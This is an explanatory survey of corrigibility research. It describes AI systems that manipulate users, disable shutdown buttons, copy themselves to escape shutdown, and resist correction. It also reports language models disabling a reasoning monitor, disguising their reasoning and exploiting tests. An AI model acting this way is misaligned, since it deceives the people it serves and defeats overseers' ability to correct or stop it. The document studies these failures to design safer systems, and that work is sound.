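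A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the right reward function, and the machine only finds out which environment it is in. Write R for a reward function, μ for an environment and h for the complete history of what the machine has done and seen. Then

P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

In an uninfluenceable process, the machine's actions can affect what it sees, and so its beliefs about μ, but not the link from μ to R. A process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the machine follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because by the laws of probability no one can expect their own beliefs about a fixed fact to move in a particular direction.

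Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. A banker's goal is easy to achieve and yields a reward of 10. A doctor's yields 1. Which of the two properties the process has depends on what the child believes about its parents:

- If the parents are sure to agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the child discovers a fact by asking either of them. The process is uninfluenceable.
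- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, asking one parent instead of the other doesn't change the odds, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents would disagree, the goal depends on whom the child asks.
- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child asks the mother and gets 10.

A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 0.5, whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because it gets 9.5 that way and only 1 by asking the father. Yet asking the father would have given a future banker 10 instead of 9.5, and a future doctor 1 instead of 0.5.

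Unriggable processes also allow manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it earns 1 if its own side loses. The coin is fair, so the agent is just as likely as before to end up with a reward for a white win. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

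Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable process, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. But even though the equivalent process is uninfluenceable, its goals may be ones that nobody would choose. In the example of the parents who answer at random, one equivalent process gives the child a goal of 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's when both parents would say "banker".

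An uninfluenceable process preserves the value of observing, since the person's answer is evidence about a goal that the machine cannot alter. It reduces the value of changing the answer only by removing the gain from acquiring an easier goal. The meal planner in the two-state example already learns this way, because the user's taste is fixed and the planner only updates its beliefs about it. It still steers her when b is above 8. To prevent this, the designer would also have to change the commission, for instance by basing it on a predicted pick.

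The designer must also specify what fact determines the goal, including what the child should want if its parents disagree. The rule of adopting the first answer was uninfluenceable only because the child believed both parents would give the same answer. If the child comes to doubt that, the incentive to choose which parent to ask first can return without any change to the rule, which is the weakness designers hoped to avoid.

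Armstrong and colleagues therefore offer a counterfactual method that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, a designer could define the child's goal as whatever it would have learned by following a fixed default, such as asking its mother. The child may still ask its father, but his answer matters only as evidence of what she would have said. Bribing her would not change the goal and would make it harder to discover. The drawback is that the child may have to estimate the outcome of a conversation that never happens.

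### Indifference to what it will learn

Another approach lets the goal change but compensates the machine for the difference in utility. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a forum post by the economist Rubi Hudson, traces this approach to MIRI's 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, which proposed giving a machine the same utility for shutting down as it would get by continuing.

Suppose the child already plans to be a banker and expects a reward of 10. If a parent tells it to be a doctor, it adopts the doctor's reward, worth 1, and receives 9 in compensation. It gets 10 whatever the parent says, so it gains nothing by choosing whom to ask. After the switch it still tries to be a good doctor, because the compensation is the same however well it does.

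But the child also gets 10 if it never asks. Compensation has reduced both the value of changing the answer and the value of observing it to zero, so the child has no incentive to find out what its parents think. A defender could reply that the machine doesn't need to ask, because people can send it corrections when they choose and it only has to not resist them.

Hudson's post mentions two other problems that this reply does not solve. A machine compensated in this way has a strong incentive to manipulate its own beliefs. If the child could convince itself that banking would bring it 1,000, its compensation for switching would rise accordingly. The machine also has no reason to build the same indifference into other machines it makes.

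### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a way to alter almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept corrections. In the main example, an agent has to reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can also make a detour to press a button that disables such requests. If the designer forbids it to refuse a shutdown, it presses the button. If the designer rewards it for shutting down, it keeps returning to the tile until it gets a request. The designer could also ban the button, but would have to think of every other method the agent might find.

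Hudson starts by letting the agent refuse any official request at no cost. Since it can refuse for free, it would waste effort by pressing the button. The designer then gives the agent a new reward for each action. This equals the total that the agent would expect under its original goal if it took the action and refused all requests, plus a small bonus δ if it actually accepts them. Writing Q for that expected total, s for the current situation and a for the action, the new reward is

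Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts requests, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses them.

The agent cares only about the reward for its current step, so it doesn't care which goal it will have later. It receives that reward when it selects an action, before carrying it out, so no action can raise the reward by changing the agent's beliefs.

The table gives invented figures for the example. Reaching the target adds 10, the detour subtracts 1, the tile produces a shutdown request nine times in ten, and δ is 2.

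| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 1 | 12 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 11 |

The agent's best option is to refuse shutdown under the original goal, but to go directly and accept shutdown under the transformed one. It doesn't try to provoke a shutdown, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not a request arrives.

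Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if official updates stopped having any effect on its goal. Hudson proves that any goal can be transformed into a corrigible one, provided it does not value the agent having a particular goal for its own sake. Until someone requests an update, an agent with the transformed goal does as well by the original goal's standard as an agent with the original goal would. The transformed goal is corrigible because its reward already assumes that the agent refuses updates, so disabling them does not change the reward, and because the agent does not look beyond the current step. To compare performance, Hudson also assumes that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. Real people might react differently to an agent that accepts correction, although they would probably be more willing to cooperate with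 it.

In a small simulated version of the example, agents with the transformed goal accepted an official shutdown in 89 or 92 per cent of training runs, depending on the layout. The tile sent a request only 90 per cent of the time, so these agents accepted almost every request they received. Ordinary agents accepted in 6 to 8 per cent of runs. Agents that could not refuse pressed the button disabling official requests in 62.5 or 80 per cent of runs, which supports the claim that blocking one way of avoiding shutdown leads an agent to use another.

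A second simulation was less decisive. Agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. Where fruit was plentiful, agents with the transformed goal accepted 98 per cent of updates, and agents that got a large reward for each update accepted 96 per cent. But the agents with the large reward often ignored ripe fruit beside them and went after supervised fruit to get the update.

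Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found that they intended to cheat. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. This shows that the models followed a description of the goal. Hudson leaves it to later experiments to test whether training would instil that goal.

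The models given the transformed goal still cheated on 92 per cent of the tasks. The transformation leaves the agent's other behaviour unchanged, as the theorem guarantees. A meal planner that earns a commission on lentils would therefore keep skewing the menu towards lentils, though it would accept any update that told it to stop. It would no longer gain anything by changing the user's decision to correct it, but it would still gain by changing what she eats.

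The ICML 2026 summary of *Corrigibility Transformation* describes the new training signal as how well each action would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected updates. In a post, Hudson proposes estimating this with the agent's own predictions, but concedes that the agent must actually refuse some updates during training for those predictions to be accurate. A commenter objected that the agent would need long training in an environment without the safeguard, which seemed feasible only in simulation. Hudson replied that a model with a good prior understanding of the world would need much less training, and that training any advanced agent outside a simulation is risky.

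The commenter also objected that the design assumes causal decision theory, in which an agent chooses actions by what they will cause. An agent with a different decision theory might coordinate with its own later steps, and so recover the long-term goal that the single-step reward was supposed to remove. Hudson expected training to select against this, but worried that training explicitly against it would not be robust.

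Even an agent that reasons as intended could still block updates. It has no reason to avoid a blocking method that has no downside for it, so Hudson advises designers to give every blocking method at least a small downside for the agent. The agent may also block updates by accident while doing something else.

### What still protects the person

A machine has reason to preserve the information in a person's choices only if its design leaves observing them worth something to it. Suppose the meal planner earns its commission on the predicted pick and can save a little money by offering everyone a single dish. That would destroy the evidence in the user's choice, even though the planner isn't trying to influence anyone. A planner evenly divided about her taste would lose 4 by offering one dish, so it offers a proper menu unless the saving is larger than that. Once it is 90 per cent sure of her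 taste, seeing one more pick is worth nothing to it, and it would offer one dish for any saving. An assistant whose whole score comes from a model of her opinions would do so from the start.

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent can have an incentive to respond to a variable only if a path of arrows leads from that variable to the agent's decision through observations that could help it. They suggest that designers may want an agent to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. But if the objective makes the person's reactions irrelevant, observing them cannot help the agent, so it loses the incentive to respond along with the incentive to manipulate. If a user complained that the posts were making her miserable, the recommender scored on her original opinions would have no reason to change the posts.

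The designer can supply a reason separately. One way is to make part of the score depend on something that only the person can reveal, as in the groceries example, although this protects her choices only while the machine has something left to learn from them. Hudson's bonus for accepting updates doesn't shrink as the machine learns. But the machine earns it whether or not she knows enough to judge when an update is needed, and Hudson relies on the original goal to give the machine a reason to keep her informed.

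## Whether an agent can learn from an action and still interfere with it

The principle of Ward and colleagues treats observing an action and manipulating it as alternatives. In the kitchen example, this holds only because the assistant falsifies the menu before the user picks, so it never learns what she would have picked from an honest one. If the assistant instead waits until she asks for fish, it can note her taste for the grocery order, then tell her that the fish has spoiled and serve lentils.

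Suppose that in the two-state example, with p = 0.5, q = 0.9 and b = 4, the supplier pays commission on what she eats. An assistant that learns her pick and then overrides it gets the groceries right nine times in ten, which is worth 9, and always earns the commission of 4. Its total is 13, compared with 11 for observing and 9 for changing. The threshold of 8 no longer matters, because overriding the pick afterwards destroys no evidence. The assistant will lie about the fish whenever the commission is worth more than what it loses by lying.

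An agent might also predict the choice without waiting for it, or change the person's situation so that her choice reveals more.

### Learning the choice, then overriding it

An ordinary intervention on a variable sends the new value to everything that depends on it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes a more selective operation, which changes the value sent to some of those dependents and lets the others receive the original. In the kitchen diagram, the grocery order still receives "fish" from the pick, while the commission receives "lentils". The agent has to choose between observing and interfering only if it must intervene on the pick itself.

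Some researchers recommend finding out what someone is about to choose before deciding whether to carry out that choice. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure of interrupting a decision-maker just before she acts, treating the choice she was about to make as her intention, deliberating, and only then acting. Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, prove that a machine that considers a human operator's intended action does better than standard approaches. This can be true even if the operator is less accurate than the machine.

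Suppose a machine chooses the right treatment for 95 per cent of routine patients but only half of unusual ones, while a doctor is right for 80 per cent of both. If four patients in five are routine, the machine alone is right 86 per cent of the time. If it asks what the doctor intends and follows her on the unusual patients, it is right 92 per cent of the time. It still overrides her on routine patients, but for their benefit. The meal planner's override is harmful because it serves the commission.

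A machine with an off switch could disconnect the switch and then watch whether anyone reaches for it. A commenter raised this possibility about *Stop button*, a forum post that proposes a utility function for a machine people can switch off. The function rates each policy in two altered versions of the machine's model of the world. In version s, someone tries to press the button whatever the machine does, and in version f, nobody tries. Let V be the machine's original utility, and let B be 1 if the button goes down and the machine shuts down, and 0 otherwise. The machine maximises

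U = B(s) + V(f),

the value of B in version s plus the value of V in version f. Since each version fixes what people want, the machine gains nothing by persuading anyone. It treats what people try to do as information about which version it is in.

The commenter asked why the machine wouldn't disable the button, see whether people tried to press it, and, if they did, conclude that its true goal was B and pursue B in some extreme way instead of shutting down. The proposer replied that B requires the shutdown to happen. V doesn't count in version s, so a machine that learns people want to stop it but stays on scores zero in that version.

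This protection comes from the utility function, not from the value of observing. A similar change in the kitchen would be for the supplier to pay only for lentils that the user asked for. The assistant would then gain nothing by swapping her dish. It could still profit by altering the menu beforehand, but that would destroy the evidence in her choice, and with b = 4 it does better to observe. Requiring the choice to take effect therefore restores the conditions under which the principle works. The follow-up post *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* generalises the idea by rewarding a machine for the causal connection between what people want and what happens.

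In the comments on *Stop button*, a critic described two ways the machine could get around the requirement. It could build a copy of itself with no button, let the original shut down, and leave the copy to pursue V. The proposer conceded that the design doesn't prevent this, but thought the incentive weak, because in version f no person presses the button and the machine need only guard against accidents and the like. The machine could also check that nobody currently wants to stop it and then start defending the button. The proposer answered a similar objection by saying that, in training, people may start wanting to stop the machine after it has begun its plan, so a machine that had locked the button away would lose B. That deters the machine only while it thinks people might still change their minds.

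### Predicting the choice instead of waiting for it

An assistant that overrides a choice still needs the person to make one. Suppose the assistant can predict, from the user's messages and past orders, what she would pick from an honest menu, and is right with probability r. It steers her to lentils and buys groceries to match the prediction. With q = 0.9, the prediction matches her taste with probability 0.1 + 0.8r, so with b = 4 the plan is worth

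10(0.1 + 0.8r) + 4 = 5 + 8r.

The plan yields 9 at r = 0.5, the same as steering her blindly, and 13 at r = 1, the same as overriding her pick. It beats observing once r exceeds 0.75. If the assistant steers only the users it expects to choose fish and observes the rest, it does better than observing everyone once its model is right just over two-thirds of the time. The deterrent can therefore fail well before the assistant can predict people reliably.

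How much a machine needs to observe a person's choices depends on what she knows and how much of her it can examine. If she knows exactly what she wants, and knows that the machine is listening, she can tell it everything at the start, and it will learn nothing more from her later choices. Real people can't do this, because nobody can write out their own utility function. If she is unaware of the machine, it has to infer her preferences from her behaviour. But a machine that can examine how she decides, in the extreme case by studying her brain, may learn her preferences faster than she could state them. It could then predict what she would do in situations she will never face, and would no longer need to observe her actual choices.

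This also weakens the hope that a machine would keep deferring to someone who is still learning what she likes. If it can examine how she forms her opinions, it can work out what she would eventually conclude without waiting for her later choices. But this works only if its method of interpreting her is right from the start, and the power to correct a machine is meant to protect people in case that method is wrong.

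Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an extreme case. It predicts that a sufficiently advanced machine, told that its goal depends on its programmers, would by default take them apart, learn everything about them at the molecular level, and then proceed without them. The formula connecting the programmers to the goal may contain a mistake, which the programmers could have noticed by watching what the machine did.

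Prediction can also give people more influence. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* considers a program that buys any asset whose price it expects to rise. This rule might go wrong if the asset is about to be frozen, or if buying it would be unethical. A system that predicts which purchases people would have objected to can avoid them without asking about each one. It acts on the predicted objection, unlike the meal planner, which uses its prediction to buy groceries but ignores it at dinner. The machine in *Stop button* would also predict people's choices. According to the post, it would probably monitor people closely for any desire to press the button, then press it for them in case they trip on the way.

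### Making the choice reveal more

An agent that gains most by observing an action still has a reason to make that action more revealing. In the two-state example, raising q from 0.9 to 1 increases the value of observing from 4 to 5, so the assistant would give up as much as 1 to make the user's pick fully revealing. If q were 0.7, it would give up as much as 3. The assistant might let her taste both dishes first, or keep her away from friends whose orders she tends to copy.

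Roboticists build machines that deliberately interfere with people's actions to learn from them. In *Information gathering actions over human internal state* (2016), an autonomous car edges into a human driver's lane to test her driving style. The results, from simulations and a user study, suggest that such probing reveals significantly more than passive observation. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also reports an advantage for probing in simulated driving. But Feng points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) that a vehicle that interacts with its driver helps shape the behaviour it observes, so what it can infer depends on how it elicited that behaviour. For example, a driver who brakes when a car cuts in may be cautious by habit or merely startled.

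A machine that learns moral preferences could stage dilemmas to see how a person chooses, since everyday life rarely forces anyone to choose between lives. AI safety researchers have called a person used this way a "morality sensor". A machine indifferent to what it will learn would have no reason to use her like this, though it might harm her for other reasons. The shared value prior makes a stranger worth questioning, and Ward lists among its drawbacks the similar problem that a machine may treat her as an "information pump" and interrogate her to extract as much as it can.

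In one example from *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, an assistant that shares a person's goals deceives her to learn more about her preferences. She is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little whether the processors are made by AMD or Intel. If both computers are the ordinary kind, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. The assistant can mislabel one as a graphics machine so that her choice reveals which kind of computer she prefers, which it will need to know when it schedules a later job for her.

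Suppose the right brand is worth 1, the right type for the later job is worth 10, and the assistant starts with a 50% chance of guessing each correctly. With honest labels, the person gets her brand and the assistant guesses the type, for an expected total of 1 + 5 = 6. With a false label, the assistant guesses the brand but gets the type right for the later job, for an expected total of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. Asking her is worth 11 minus a penalty for the question, so the assistant asks only if that penalty is below 0.5. The paper proves that the incentive to interfere disappears when the person and the assistant can exchange unlimited messages without penalty, but acknowledges that asking before every decision would be cumbersome.

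More accurate choices aren't always more informative. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies a machine that learns from people, called teachers, who compare pairs of items. The teachers make mistakes by the same formula as the person in the off-switch game, except that the gap in reward between the two items replaces U and β is inverted, so a larger β means a more rational teacher. A perfectly rational teacher always picks the better item, which shows which item is better but not by how much. A less rational teacher makes mistakes mostly when the items are close in value, so the mistakes show how close they are.

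The most useful teacher depends on what the machine already believes. A machine learns most from a very rational teacher when it has no idea which item is better, but may learn more from a less rational one, with β near 1, when it is fairly sure of the order. Barnett and colleagues simulated a restaurant recommender that chose among 21 teachers, with β between 0 and 4, for each of 100 comparisons. The recommender did better when it chose the teacher likely to improve its beliefs most than when it always asked the most rational one, and the best choice shifted towards less rational teachers as it learned.

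The simulated teachers all shared one reward function, and the machine knew each one's β, which it would rarely know for real people. Barnett and colleagues also measured information by how accurate the machine's beliefs became, so an answer they counted as more informative might not improve any decision. *Human irrationality* (2021) similarly concludes that a machine can learn more from the behaviour of some irrational people than from that of rational people, provided that it models the irrationality correctly.

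If mistakes are informative, a machine may gain by causing them. Suppose the assistant knows that its user prefers lentils to fish, but not whether by 1 or by 4, which it considers equally likely. It must make a decision that depends on the answer and is worth 10 if it gets it right. If she chooses carefully, she picks lentils either way and it learns nothing. If it rushes her so that β = 1, she picks fish 27 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 and 2 per cent when it is 4. Using her pick raises the expected value of the decision from 5 to about 6.25, while her mistakes lower the expected value of her dinner by about 0.17. The assistant therefore gains by rushing her even if it counts her loss as its own.

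Ward also notes that a threat can be informative, because whether the target gives in is evidence of what she prefers. Suppose 60 of a hundred users prefer lentils and 40 prefer fish, by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 10, and nobody makes mistakes. An honest menu shows who prefers fish, but not by how much. If the assistant adds a surcharge of 5 to the fish, only 20 users still pick it, and the assistant learns that they prefer fish by more than 5. But the surcharge manipulates the other 20 fish-lovers into choosing lentils, so the assistant sells 80 lentil dinners instead of 60 and can no longer tell which lentil buyers prefer fish.

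### Setting an action and altering the policy behind it

A person's policy is the rule that determines her action from her tastes and circumstances. The assistant sets her action when it makes her pick lentils regardless of her taste. It alters her policy when it changes how her pick depends on her taste, which is control in Shachter and Heckerman's sense. Her actions under the altered policy may reveal more or less about her taste than before.

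| What the assistant does (p = 0.5, q = 0.9, b = 4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Sets the pick to lentils without learning her choice | 9 |
| Leaves her alone and observes | 11 |
| Makes her pick fully revealing, then observes | 12 |
| Observes her usual pick, then overrides it | 13 |
| Makes her pick fully revealing, then overrides it | 14 |

The principle deters the assistant from setting her pick blindly and from altering her policy in ways that hide her taste, but not from overriding a pick it has already seen. It also gives the assistant a reason to alter her policy in ways that expose her taste, and raising the value of observing strengthens that reason. Doubling the stake on θ doubles the commission needed to make steering worthwhile, but it also doubles the value to the assistant of making her pick fully revealing, from 1 to 2. Ward's remedy for manipulation and his worry about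 information pumps therefore both stem from the value of observing.

### Welcome questions and shared goals

Much of this interference may be harmless. The simplest way to make someone's behaviour more revealing is to ask her a clear question, and people often want a machine to ask before it acts. In an assistance game, the time she spends answering lowers the reward that she and the machine share. If her answer adds 1 to that reward and the time spent answering subtracts less than 1, both gain from the question.

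This defence doesn't cover strangers. In the vaccine game, team M's assistant counts its own effort in interrogating team T's human, but not her effort in being interrogated. If questioning leaves her worse off by 3 and the assistant better off by 1, the assistant will go ahead. The shared value prior doesn't make it place any value on her getting what she wants.

An agent can also use a question to choose the answer it gets, like the child who asked whichever parent would name the easier career. The agent in *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* is undecided between baking cakes and causing deaths, and finds causing deaths easier. It does best by asking the one person who would answer "death" instead of the hundred who would answer "cake". The fact that the agent asked before acting is not by itself a reason to welcome its question.

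The shared objective offers more protection against harm to the machine's own user. Whatever hurts her lowers the machine's reward, and no improvement in her groceries would make up for dissecting her to learn her taste. A reader of the Arbital article suggested that a machine that thinks most actions are likely to be disastrous by the true standard should take only small steps until it knows more. It would then have a reason to start with safer ways of learning, such as asking, provided its designers gave enough weight at the start to the possibility of disaster.

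Smaller harms are harder to rule out this way. When the assistant can't ask about the computers, it will use the false label unless the harm of being deceived exceeds 4.5. The problem is worse when the machine serves many people with similar preferences, because what it learns from one person improves its decisions for all of them. If the machine simply adds up their rewards, a gain of 1 for each of a million users could outweigh a serious harm to one of them.

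The machine also has to recognise when it causes harm. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* describes an assistance game in which a robot can begin by drugging or tricking a person, who then follows a different policy. The robot could interpret her as having always had a compound preference, for one aim if it manipulates her and another if it doesn't. Manipulating her would then seem legitimate, and the robot could choose whichever aim is easier to satisfy. The post's objection is that she knows her actual preference, not the compound one. But her behaviour fits both, so the robot can't count the manipulation as a loss without a further assumption about what she values.

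## When observing is worth little or less than nothing

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that an agent never loses by looking at free evidence. Good's theorem guarantees this only for a single agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by the standard rule, called conditioning. Real machines may not meet these conditions. People complicate matters further, because they make their own decisions, see different things from the machine, and may know that it is watching. If observing a person is worth nothing or less, even a small gain from interfering makes interfering the better option for the machine.

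### The hotel booking

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) asks whether the theorem supports the conclusions drawn from it in the off-switch game. He uses an example from Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob proposes the booking and lets her decide, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves. The bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected utility of 18.

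In another version, Rob is 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel, and its value to her lies anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

According to Neth, Rob might still not ask Alice, either because he doesn't value learning or because he doubts that her answer would reveal what she actually prefers.

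### Agents that would rather not know

Some agents avoid information because they don't maximise expected utility. Neth's main example is an agent who follows risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended as a better description of many people's preferences. The agent values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function is the probability itself, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use the square of the probability instead.

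Suppose the meal planner can place a bulk order worth 10 if the user likes lentils and −20 if she doesn't, and the two are equally likely. Not ordering is worth 0, so neither kind of planner would order without more evidence. The planner could first read her old messages, which have a one in five chance of raising its confidence that she likes lentils to 90 per cent and will otherwise lower it to 40 per cent. An ordinary planner reads them and orders only if its confidence rises, for an expected gain of 0.18 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 1.4.

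A planner that squares probabilities would also order after reading encouraging messages, because it would then value the order at −20 + 30 × 0.9² = 4.3. But beforehand, it values reading the messages at −20 + 20 × 0.98² + 10 × 0.18², or about −0.47, so it prefers not to read them. The 2 per cent risk that the messages will mislead it into a bad order outweighs the 18 per cent chance that they will lead it to a good one.

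Neth also discusses agents that work with a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and draws on earlier research to show that aversion to this kind of ambiguity can make an agent avoid information. Designers might want such agents when they have too little data for exact probabilities, or because many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity. Neth finds it reasonable to reply that designers should not build these agents if they would be less willing to defer, but thinks that giving them up would be a significant loss.

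Even an expected utility maximiser can refuse to look if it doubts how it will react to what it sees. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, imagines Ann, who can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. She thinks that the second toss will match the first with a probability of two-thirds. A modest bet wins or loses $1, and a rash one wins $2 or loses $10. If she bets without seeing the first toss, she can expect 0 at best. If she sees it and updates correctly, the modest bet is worth 1/3. But she thinks that with probability ε she will overreact and make the rash bet, which by her present probabilities is worth −2. Looking is therefore worth

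(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

which is negative if ε is above 1/7. (Neth has her overreact by becoming 90 per cent confident, at which point the two bets are actually tied, so she has to go slightly further.) Ann may never overreact in fact. Her suspicion is enough, and Neth thinks that similar suspicions explain why teachers mark essays without looking at the names.

Artificial agents also have reason to doubt that they will update correctly. Exact conditioning is computationally intractable in general, as is approximating it, and an advanced agent would know that its hardware can fail. Neth argues that if an agent has any non-zero probability of updating wrongly, there is some decision in which it should refuse free information. The argument doesn't show how common such decisions are. Ann, for example, would decline to look only if she put her risk of overreacting above 14 per cent.

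None of this would stop Rob from asking if Alice never made mistakes and her answer took effect automatically. Whatever the hotel is worth to her, her decision gets her that amount or 0, whichever is higher, so asking can't turn out worse than booking or doing nothing. An agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility to find that attractive, and how it updates doesn't matter because it has no further decision to make. If Rob instead hears the answer and then decides for himself, aversion to information lowers the value of observing Alice, perhaps below zero, but doesn't change the value of simply booking.

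### Asking without trusting the answer

Neth's other reason doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory. Suppose Rob is a standard agent, 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel, but thinks that with probability ε her answer will be the opposite of what she prefers. If Rob does whatever the answer says, the expected utility is

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2 per cent, so Rob books without asking.

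This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because an agent that defers can't ignore the answer. At an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring is worth 39.7. Hearing Alice's answer and then deciding is worth 40, the same as not asking, because Rob would book whatever she said. Even after a refusal, Rob would think there was a 16 per cent chance that she wanted the hotel and would value booking it at 2.8. The 1.2 per cent limit is the error rate at which a refusal stops changing Rob's mind. Above that rate, observing her answer adds nothing, and deferring to it is worse than not asking.

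A designer could reduce the error by fixing a bad microphone, but Neth points out that people also lie about their preferences, deceive themselves, and mislead others strategically. A designer could instead build Rob to assume that Alice's answers are always right. Neth replies that a machine that understood people so poorly would do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game *Diplomacy*, and would be unlikely to be put to important use.

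If Rob's initial probabilities are sensible, he is arguably right not to ask, since Alice's refusal would probably be a mistake. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and it now requires them to specify the right initial probabilities over those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

Neth thinks the problem is serious even if machines would defer almost every time, because a single failure could be irreversible. In Russell's example, a machine stops climate change with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange. Neth also sees no good reason to think that failures would be rare, since people often send misleading signals. He gives no estimate of how rare they would be, and his examples show only that deference isn't guaranteed. That is enough for his argument against the claim that such machines are *provably* beneficial.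 Proving that claim takes strong assumptions that may not fit real machines, since weaker ones prove little. He doesn't object to the broader idea of teaching machines what people want as they go along.

### When the person and the machine see different things

Alice knows what the hotel is worth to her, but in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a person and a machine each see only part of the situation. The moves are the same as in the original off-switch game, and the players share a payoff that depends on the whole situation. The person is perfectly rational, the payoff includes no penalty for asking her advice, and in the basic game neither player can send the other a message.

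In the main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works properly on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth the following:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
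|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to judge by her own version alone. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses it. On 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do best if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when it has modern code, because she can then infer from being asked that the code is modern. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

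Her decisions can still be good evidence despite this result. Suppose the assistant has legacy code and she would still refuse on 1.0 and allow on 2.0. Obeying her is worth −0.5 on average, and running the code unasked is worth 1. If the assistant could hear her answer and then choose freely, it would learn which version she had. It would run the code when she refused and hold it back when she agreed, for an average of 1.5. Deferring is worth less than acting alone, as with Rob at a 2 per cent error rate, but here her answer would still be worth hearing.

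Giving a person more information can make a machine defer to her less, although at the extremes the machine does defer more to a better-informed person. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine's observations add nothing to hers, it can always wait without loss, and if hers add nothing to its observations, it never needs to wait. In their example of a case between these extremes, her system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant is equally likely to have code of type A or type B.

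| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. She refuses the code if the digit is 1 and allows it if it is 2. For an assistant with code A, waiting is worth 1 on average and running the code unasked is worth 2/3, so it waits. It also waits with code B.

Suppose she can now see the whole number. If the assistant kept waiting with both types of code, she would start to allow the code on 1.1 as well, because she couldn't tell which type it was and B works well there. That would be a mistake with code A, so waiting with code A is now worth only 1/3. Running it without asking is still worth 2/3, so the assistant stops consulting her about it. Her expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but half the time she can no longer stop the machine.

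Letting the assistant and the person communicate can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. But if the assistant can tell the person everything it sees, it can always wait without loss.

Garber and colleagues argue that a machine that bypasses a person only when this raises her payoff may still be objectionable, because the payoff may leave out part of what she cares about. If it does, her chance to stop the machine matters more than it appears to in the game. They leave open how often such situations arise outside examples designed to produce them.

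If a person doesn't draw any conclusion from being asked, giving her more information can lower the payoff, because she uses it without allowing for what the assistant knows. An assistant that could choose what to show her would sometimes have a reason to show her less.

### Hiding things from a person who shares the goal

Neth notes that Good's argument doesn't work for an agent deciding whether somebody else should get evidence. An assistant that controls what its user sees is in this position.

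*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* gives an example in which an assistant and a user want the same thing and both play optimally. The user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package so she can install one. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other programs on her machine. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Suppose two of the six versions on the list will work. If she picks from the full list, she has a one in three chance of success. If the assistant removes the four that won't work, she is certain to succeed, even if she doesn't know it has changed the list.

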